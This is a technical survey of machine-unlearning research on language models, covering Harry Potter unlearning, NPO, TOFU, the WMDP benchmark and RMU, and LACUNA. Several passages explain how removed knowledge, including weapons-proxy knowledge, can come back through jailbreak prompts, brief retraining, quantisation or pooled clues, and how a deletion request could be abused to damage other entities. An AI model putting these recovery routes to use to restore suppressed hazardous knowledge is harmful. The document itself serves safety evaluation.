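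Their first source of alternatives was a comparison between two models. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, along with a million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" model turns to Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing earlier in the text mentions the series. A token whose logit rises in the reinforced model probably has a connection to the books, so the method lowers it:

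$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero, and the experiment used $\alpha = 5$. Suppose the text so far is "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", and the two models give these invented logits:

| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic |
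|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Jack | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Sam | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| purple | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

"Harry" drops from first place to last, and "Jack" becomes the generic prediction. Without ReLU, the formula would also raise the scores of words whose logits had fallen. "Purple" would then score 11 and become the top prediction, although it makes no sense in the sentence.

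The comparison sometimes fails. If the baseline model ranks "Ron" highest and the reinforced model raises only the probability of "Hermione", the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely word. Further training also makes little difference when the baseline already gives a character's name a probability close to 1.

The second source of alternatives was a rewritten version of the books. GPT-4 listed distinctive terms from passages and suggested generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 terms. Llama 2 then predicted the next words in the rewritten passages, where it was less likely to predict words about magic. For example, when an ordinary name replaced "Harry Potter" in "Harry Potter studies", it might predict "art" instead of "magic".

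Rewriting could also teach the model to be inconsistent. From the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich therefore excluded repeated terms from the training loss and lowered the probability of replacements that had already appeared.

The final procedure combines the two sources by taking $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula from the rewritten passage and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ from the original one. The token with the highest generic logit becomes the training target. The original Llama 2 then trains on the unaltered text of the books, with these targets in place of the real next words. For example, in a passage where the characters direct their wands into every corner, the target for "wands" is "gaze".

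### Cost and results

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour or, according to another passage in the paper, half an hour on four GPUs. Both figures are far below the 184,000 GPU-hours of pretraining. To measure the effect, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the model's completions for familiarity with the books. Explicit names and details from the books counted five times as much as general wizardry. A second score measured how much probability the model gave to Harry Potter terms after 30 shorter prompts.

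| Measure | Before | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity in completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity in probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.657 |

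Scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. The new model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Each half of the method did worse alone. Comparing models without rewriting the text failed on simple prompts, such as the one about best friends. Rewriting alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered the benchmark scores further.

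Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools and completed a sentence with "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They argued that none of the leaks required having read the novels. This is a fair defence by the retraining standard, since a model trained without the novels might know those things too. But they had also trained against encyclopedia-style entries, so they were aiming to remove more than the novels.

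### What others still found in the model

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran the model on a 2019 iMac, asked it ten questions, and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter. One answer correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magic in the series, but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Asked about "he who shall not be named", the model invented a video-game villain called Voldemar Grunther. Shostack later described a man in Britain whose name, Harry Potter, had made his life ridiculous, and the model explained the problem and named J.K. Rowling. Ten questions are too few to measure how often the model reveals what it was meant to forget, but the answers are enough to disprove a claim of complete erasure.

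In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more systematically. It scored 77% lower than the original Llama 2 on their version of the familiarity measure, compared with 98% lower in the first paper. Jailbreak prompts and short summaries of the books raised the score somewhat, and brief retraining on about a tenth of the text brought it close to the original model's.

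Their trivia test is stronger evidence that the model had not forgotten Harry Potter. The model did slightly better than the original Llama 2 on short-answer questions about the books, and nearly as well when choosing between two answers. Lynch and colleagues explain that a high familiarity score requires text full of Harry Potter terms, which the training taught the model to avoid. Answering a quiz question is a different task. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, and for easy questions these picked out the right answer as accurately as they did with the original model. The fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model continued a story much more than it changed what the model knew.

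The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape. Lynch and colleagues found that the model remained less familiar with the books than Llama 2 in Russian and Spanish, though Llama 2 was poor in those languages. The two findings are compatible, because a model can score lower on average and still answer basic questions.

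### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Eldan and Russinovich's method needs a replacement for every token. Gradient ascent needs only the text to forget, and it is much simpler. It minimises the average log-probability of the unwanted text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and the average runs over the forget set. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training can always lower the average further.

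Gradient ascent also pushes harder on tokens the model has already forgotten than on those it knows well. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its logit has size $1 - p$, so the push grows from 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the token to 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.1%. The same weights produce all the model's other text, so continued training eventually ruins that too. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this catastrophic collapse. In its experiments, forgetting improved briefly before the model's general ability fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Stopping early can help, but the right moment varied from task to task without a clear pattern.

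Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), starts from DPO, the preference training that the Antislop experiments used for comparison. NPO keeps the rejected answer and drops the preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. The 1 inside the logarithm stops the penalty from falling below zero. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

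$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves identically to gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.02 once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, and training then does little to lower its probability further. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight shrink more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

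NPO's restraint may weaken its removal of the target data, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes that data more strongly. Neither penalty specifies what the model should write instead, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) cites this as the reason gradient ascent and similar methods tend to produce random tokens. Developers usually add ordinary training on a retain set, which at least keeps the model writing sentences.

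### TOFU and its fictitious authors

An unlearned Llama 2 should be compared with a Llama 2 that never saw Harry Potter, but nobody has one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having models forget invented facts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 200, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute because the pretraining isn't repeated.

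To compare the two models, TOFU uses a truth ratio. For the question about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the correct answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, $R$ is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the truth. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording.

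Each model gives one ratio per question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting, because the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the one never trained on the authors. This doesn't prove that the models are the same. Two authors provide only 40 questions, for instance, so the test could easily miss a small difference.

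None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, made a model forget well and left it usable. One model answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". Zhang and colleagues later found that NPO with a retain set was the only method to pass the test for forgetting 20 authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the retain set, it could even make the model forget 90% of the authors. The retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

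*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning. TOFU's fictional authors are a reasonable stand-in for a private person with one Wikipedia article, the kind of person Maini and colleagues expect to ask for deletion. They resemble Harry Potter much less, because a model learns about them in a few rounds of fine-tuning, whereas it learns about Harry Potter throughout pretraining, from many kinds of text.

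### What belongs to Harry Potter

The novels also contain trains from London, boarding-school rules and creatures from much older stories. Eldan and Russinovich use a dictionary to set a rough boundary, treating distinctive terms as part of the target and ordinary words as general English. They acknowledge that this works better for novels full of invented names than it would for a textbook. The dictionary also doesn't determine whether the model should know who directed the films.

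Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model had lost knowledge of English mythology and of the production of the Harry Potter films. The loss of mythology is a side effect, since a model trained without the novels would have learned those stories elsewhere. Whether the loss of film knowledge is also a side effect depends on what the developer was asked to remove. A publisher concerned about copied passages has no reason to remove a director's name, but someone who wants no trace of the series does. Eldan and Russinovich expected some loss of this kind and assumed that a developer could repair it by training on related material, though such training might also bring back some of what was meant to be removed.

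TOFU shows the same pattern under controlled conditions. When Llama 2 unlearned ten fictitious authors by gradient ascent with a retain set, its answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and those about general facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues attribute this to related knowledge being entangled in the model. The questions' similar format may also contribute, because all the fictitious authors came from one template.

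Developers can't list everything a model should still know after it forgets a topic, so *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests retained knowledge at several distances from the target. If the target is the Challenger disaster, the nearest questions cover other facts about the space shuttle Challenger, the next cover the shuttle Columbia and its loss, and the furthest cover other accidents and missions. A comparable test for Harry Potter could start with Rowling's other novels and the film actors' other roles, then move out to British boarding schools and London stations.

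*Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that too narrow a forget set leaves memorised material in the model, while too broad a set damages other knowledge. In the experiments with broad sets, most of the damage came from training against material the model had never learned. A developer should therefore check what the model knows about the series before deciding what to train against.

Real questions can also mix what a model should forget with what it should retain. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. A model that had never seen the first author invented a genre for him and correctly named the second author's genre. A model trained to answer "I don't know" refused both questions. ECO, a method that uses a classifier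 to detect forbidden questions, answered both correctly in one example but often refused both in the wider test. Gradient ascent was more consistent, though its answers were worse overall. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built around such overlaps, common methods also do poorly on retained facts when a question mixes them with forgotten ones.

### Prompts and filters as rivals

If these methods mostly teach a model to recognise forbidden questions, a simple filter might do as well. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. For Harry Potter, they told ordinary models to answer "as if you never knew about it". The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score, a smaller drop than Eldan and Russinovich achieved with 20 steps of fine-tuning. With the same instruction, Llama 2 13B did better than the 7B model after those 20 steps, and GPT-4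 did better than all the Llama models. The comparison is uneven, because larger models follow instructions better. As a side effect, the instruction also sharply lowered Llama 2 7B's score on the HellaSwag benchmark, from 0.577 to 0.189.

On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, but filters worked very well. The table shows results for 20 forgotten authors. The system is correct if it refuses to answer a question about a forgotten author, or if its answer about any other author matches the original.

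| Filter on the answer | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked whether a listed author appears | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4, asked the same | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Classifier trained on TOFU | 97% | 93% |
| Keyword search for the names | 92% | 100% |

A later version of the keyword search, which checked the question as well as the answer, raised the success rate from 92% to 99.7%. The one failure used only an author's surname. This is the same kind of filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer", and it nearly solves a leading unlearning benchmark. It works so well there because each question concerns one author with an invented name, and GPT-4, which wrote the questions, was told to include the author's full name in every one. Text about real people rarely identifies them so consistently.

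Thaker and colleagues argue from this result that filters deserve serious consideration when users can reach a model only through a company's service, especially since fine-tuning has not proved reliable either. One could also conclude that the filters succeed only because the benchmarks are weak, and the same team largely agrees. The team later found that ECO's classifier had separated dangerous from harmless questions partly by the word "college" in an automatic heading. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

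The objection about weak tests is convincing, but it applies less to TOFU as Maini and colleagues designed it. A model never trained on an author usually makes up an answer, so a fixed refusal would not match its output. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail that comparison. The filters do very well when researchers count only refusals and correct answers, which may be the right measure for a company that only wants to keep a name out of the model's output.

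### The dispute over "machine unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues think much of this confusion comes from using one term for different goals, so they want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, and Eldan and Russinovich's method as knowledge editing because it trains the model towards replacement answers. They praise TOFU for including a retrained reference but point out that several later papers used its questions without that comparison. A method can then score well just by withholding the expected answer.

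Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often enough, provided nobody describes it as removing the data's influence. Some researchers would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with its own test. It also seems more practical, because the word is already widely used in this broad sense.

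The objection about cost is harder to answer, since few researchers can afford to retrain a large model to check their work. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller model or a copy saved before training on the unwanted data. Eldan and Russinovich also tested their method on Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights trained only on synthetic text, after training it on the Harry Potter material themselves. They could have compared the unlearned version with the original Phi-1.5 instead of a retrained model, but they reported only that the results were similar to those for Llama 2.

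## Removing knowledge of weapons: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

The Harry Potter experiment started from a known set of books, but a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons has no such set of texts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for this kind of knowledge and a method, RMU, for removing it. Other researchers have since used both to check whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights.

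### What the questions measure

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote its questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version had 4,157 questions. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

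The questions are a proxy for weapons knowledge because a public test on how to build weapons would help people build them. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. General biology should stay in the model, and instructions for making a pathogen are too dangerous to publish even in a test. WMDP covers the level in between, which includes knowledge such as expert virology that people would need before they could use the most dangerous information. A model that loses this middle level should also lose much of the most dangerous knowledge.

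Li and colleagues could partly check this using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The open model Zephyr 7B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports the proxy, though only for one model and one method.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is more informative, but it doesn't distinguish a model that never learned virology from one that is confused by its vocabulary. The software takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit as the answer, so both models would score 25%.

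### How RMU works

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, trains a model to produce useless activations when it reads about the forbidden subject. Unlike steering, it changes the weights. The training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\big\|h(t) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\big\|h(t) - h_0(t)\big\|^2$$

Here $h(t)$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's activations there. $F$ is the forget text and $R$ is the retain text. The direction $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. The forget term pulls activations on dangerous text towards $c\,u$, and the retain term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term.

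For Zephyr, $c$ was 6.5 and $\alpha$ was 1,200. Suppose activations have only two numbers and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). A forget token with activations (0.9, 1.2) differs from the target by 3 and 4, so its penalty is 9 + 16 = 25. Moving a retain token by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. Training can therefore move the forget token far only by changing the weights in ways that hardly affect harmless text.

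An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction of steering made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations larger, which later layers can't process. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of the subject, but its loss doesn't require the facts to be removed. It also changes weights in only three layers, so any knowledge stored in the other layers remains.

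The forget text came from biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking. The retain text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain text, but RMU worked better without them because related text partly retaught the subject. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

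### The scores in 2024

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU on three open models of the time.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
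| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU clearly beat the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of the three on WMDP biology, only lowered the score to 43.8 and badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation.

The losses in virology and computer security are serious. Zephyr's margin over random guessing fell by 84% on WMDP biology, from 38.7 points to 6.2, but by 97% on ordinary virology, from 27.4 points to 0.9. RMU therefore removed proportionally more of the harmless virology than of the dangerous biology. The same was true of Yi, but not of Mixtral. These losses barely affect the overall MMLU score because it averages dozens of subjects. Claude Fable 5's near-total refusal to discuss biology was similarly hard to see in its average score.

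Later work examines how unlearning affects harmless questions close to the removed subject. *RA$^2$* (2026) adds a name, citation or other cue from the forbidden subject to ordinary questions, then tests models unlearned on WMDP. Some models that had kept their MMLU scores failed questions they could otherwise answer. Such failures are to be expected from a method that disrupts activations whenever it detects the subject. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained fact was to the forget set in the model's activations and found that unlearning damaged the closest facts most. To reduce the damage, it trains more often on those facts.

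*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies people, brands and other entities whose activations in a model point in nearly the same direction. Removing one can damage what the model knows about another, even if the two seem unrelated. Someone could exploit this by asking a company to remove a permitted entity in order to damage the model's knowledge of a different one. The company's checks would pass because they cover only the requested entity, and the model might go on answering fluently but wrongly about the other. The proposed defence compares activations before unlearning to find which protected entities are at risk, then repairs the model's knowledge of them afterwards. In tests on two families of models, it restored most of the damaged knowledge and kept the requested entities suppressed.

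### Recovery or new teaching?

Li and colleagues tried to recover the missing knowledge in several ways. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original Yi model in under 50 steps on each of two prompts, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

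When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text, however, its WMDP score recovered. They acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They intended RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before release, so users cannot retrain the model afterwards.

A recovery like this is hard to interpret, because the forget text contains the subject that the model is supposed to have lost. The retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two:

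1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the retrained model gives the correct years for the held-out events, it must still have had them in its weights. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a model could not pass by forgetting only one wording.

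They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts were historical years, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlaps. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

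For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning helped little. On the historical years, accuracy after retraining remained high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on retained material to 25%.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the original score would be 35 points above chance and the recovered score 27.8 points above it, or 79% as much. Most of the knowledge survived by either calculation.

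Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays as a control. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, most were still recoverable after RMU, but recovery rates for the other two methods were below 35%. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove, so benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model facts by fine-tuning, could make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for a subject learned in pretraining.

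Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could miss well-hidden facts by building a model with hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the untouched first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining on other birthdays. The test still can't prove that a fact is gone, since each fact might be hidden in a different place. It also doesn't apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

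### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) classifies unlearning by whether brief retraining restores the forgotten material and whether the model also lost other knowledge. Ideally, unlearning is irreversible and leaves other knowledge intact. The main tests removed scientific abstracts and computer code, which are easier to study than weapons knowledge. For two of the methods, retraining after a single removal request brought accuracy on the forget set back to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%.

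In further tests, the same model, Yi 6B, received many requests in a row. The table shows its accuracy in percent after unlearning and after retraining.

| Method | Text used for retraining | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | None | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate, 100 requests | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate, 100 requests | Forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
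| Training selected weights, 50 requests | Half the retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 |
| The same at a higher learning rate, 50 requests | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 |

After gradient ascent at the low learning rate, retraining restored nearly everything the model seemed to have lost. At the high rate, the damage was permanent. Accuracy before retraining was very low in both cases, so it was a poor guide to whether the model would recover. A better guide was how far the activations had moved from the original along their two main directions. Xu and colleagues measured an average distance of about 12 at the low rate and 133 at the high rate. A small change near the output can spoil a model's answers while leaving the earlier layers almost unchanged.

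Xu and colleagues describe the results for selected weights as seemingly irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. That description is generous, because accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 10 to 14 points. The retraining was also gentler because it used no forget text. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Anyone who publishes an unlearned model can't assume that no one who downloads it will have such text, particularly when the subject is ordinary virology.

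### Rounding and pooled clues

Quantisation sometimes restores removed knowledge without any training. It stores weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. With four bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these include 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so quantisation undoes the change. Unlearning usually makes small changes to protect other knowledge, and quantisation can erase many of them.

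*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of quantisation on unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantisation. People routinely quantise open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they could restore the knowledge without meaning to. Larger changes to the weights would survive quantisation better but would probably do more damage to the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues found that quantisation can't restore a model whose general performance has collapsed, since it changes the weights too little.

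Related knowledge can also reveal a removed fact. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), several copies of an unlearned model exchanged messages before giving a final answer, and another model tried to reconstruct the removed facts from their output. It succeeded about 15% of the time from final answers alone. When it could also read the messages, it succeeded about 42% of the time under ordinary unlearning and 19% under a method designed to prevent such leaks.

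In 14 of 200 cases with ordinary unlearning, the reader could reconstruct the whole fact from the pooled messages but not from any single one. The researchers found complementary clues in ten of these. Deleting the key clues left only one fact recoverable, while deleting the same length of irrelevant text left nine. The numbers are small, but the comparison is convincing. Testing only an unlearned model's final answers would miss that facts can be recovered this way.

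### Making removal last

Some methods try to make a model resist later fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to the activations that harmful text produces, to leave less information for retraining to use. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model supplied by the method's designers, trying many learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Another method, TAR, trains a model to withstand tampering, but its designers showed that fine-tuning a small set of added weights gets around it. Resistance to one kind of retraining is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others.

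A more thorough approach is distillation, in which a new student model, starting from random weights, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the unlearned model, called the teacher. If the suppressed knowledge no longer affects the teacher's outputs, the student has no way to acquire it, even if it remains in the teacher's weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. To save computation, their method, UNDO, starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of everything else, which the student then has to relearn from the teacher. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the student trained with the strongest setting resisted relearning the removed knowledge as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used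 60% to 80% as much computation. UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP more robust.

That saving is modest for a large model. RMU needed at most 500 updates to the weights, whereas most people who adapt someone else's model can't run a method that needs even 60% of the compute used in pretraining. Distillation also copies any gaps in the teacher's knowledge, so a student of an RMU model would probably be poor at ordinary virology too.

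### Choosing a layer for each fact

RMU disrupts activations at the same layer for every text. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that this layer is wrong for many facts. They compared a model fine-tuned on all of TOFU's fictitious authors with one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. The second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those authors, because much of any answer is ordinary wording. They then copied the first model's activations at a single layer and token into the second model. When the layer was suitable, the second model predicted every token correctly.

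The second model's layers could not supply the answer, so the copied activations must have contained it. Those layers only had to turn it into a word. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should stop the answer from forming, without changing the later layers that turn it into a word. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely from token to token.

TULIP estimates this layer by applying the model's final output step to the activations at each layer. It picks the earliest layer from which the correct token stays in first place, then trains the model to minimise

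$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{h \cdot w}{\|h\|\,\|w\|}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the vector of normalised activations at that layer, and $w$ is the direction that raises the correct token's logit. The loss is zero when $h$ and $w$ are at right angles, so the activations no longer raise that logit. A retain term similar to RMU's, but applied at every layer, keeps activations on other text near their original values.

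On Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 TOFU authors to forget, TULIP averaged a p-value of 0.72 on the test that compares a model with one never trained on those authors. RMU averaged 0.04, below the 0.05 needed to pass. The two methods preserved other knowledge equally well. TULIP's advantage was less consistent on smaller models. On Llama 3.2 3B, TULIP averaged 0.16 and another method, LUNAR, averaged 0.37, but LUNAR removed more of the model's other knowledge.

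Kim and colleagues also report that TULIP outperformed competing methods on WMDP and withstood paraphrasing and quantisation. Retraining is a harder test than paraphrasing or quantisation. The TOFU results also concern facts learned in fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than knowledge learned in pretraining.

### LACUNA and the location of knowledge

If unlearning leaves knowledge behind, it may be changing the wrong weights. Researchers normally can't check this, because they don't know which weights store a fact. Using a tracing method to find them would only show whether tracing and unlearning pick the same weights, and Hase and colleagues had already found that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

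In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by deciding in advance where a model would store certain facts. They continued pretraining 1-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of the open OLMo models on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided 1,200 fictitious people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights.

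Three groups then became the forget set and three the retain set. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score for how strongly the method had targeted it, using for example the size of the change or whether it reversed the original training. They measured precision as

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight assigned to the forget set and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random weight outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and one that changed weights indiscriminately would get 0.5.

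For email addresses in the smaller model, the best current method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both choose parts of the model to change, did no better. SimNPO had performed very well on the usual tests of output, so those tests are almost useless for judging whether a method has changed the right weights. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple form of gradient ascent with a retain set, changing only the weights at the true locations. This scored 0.915, made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, and harmed its general ability less.

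They then retrained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people and asked for each forgotten email address 200 times. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many of the addresses, and those unlearned with SimNPO leaked some. The method that was given the locations led to the fewest leaks. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, however, SimNPO prevented leaks just as well without precise targeting, so precision can't be the only reason forgetting lasts.

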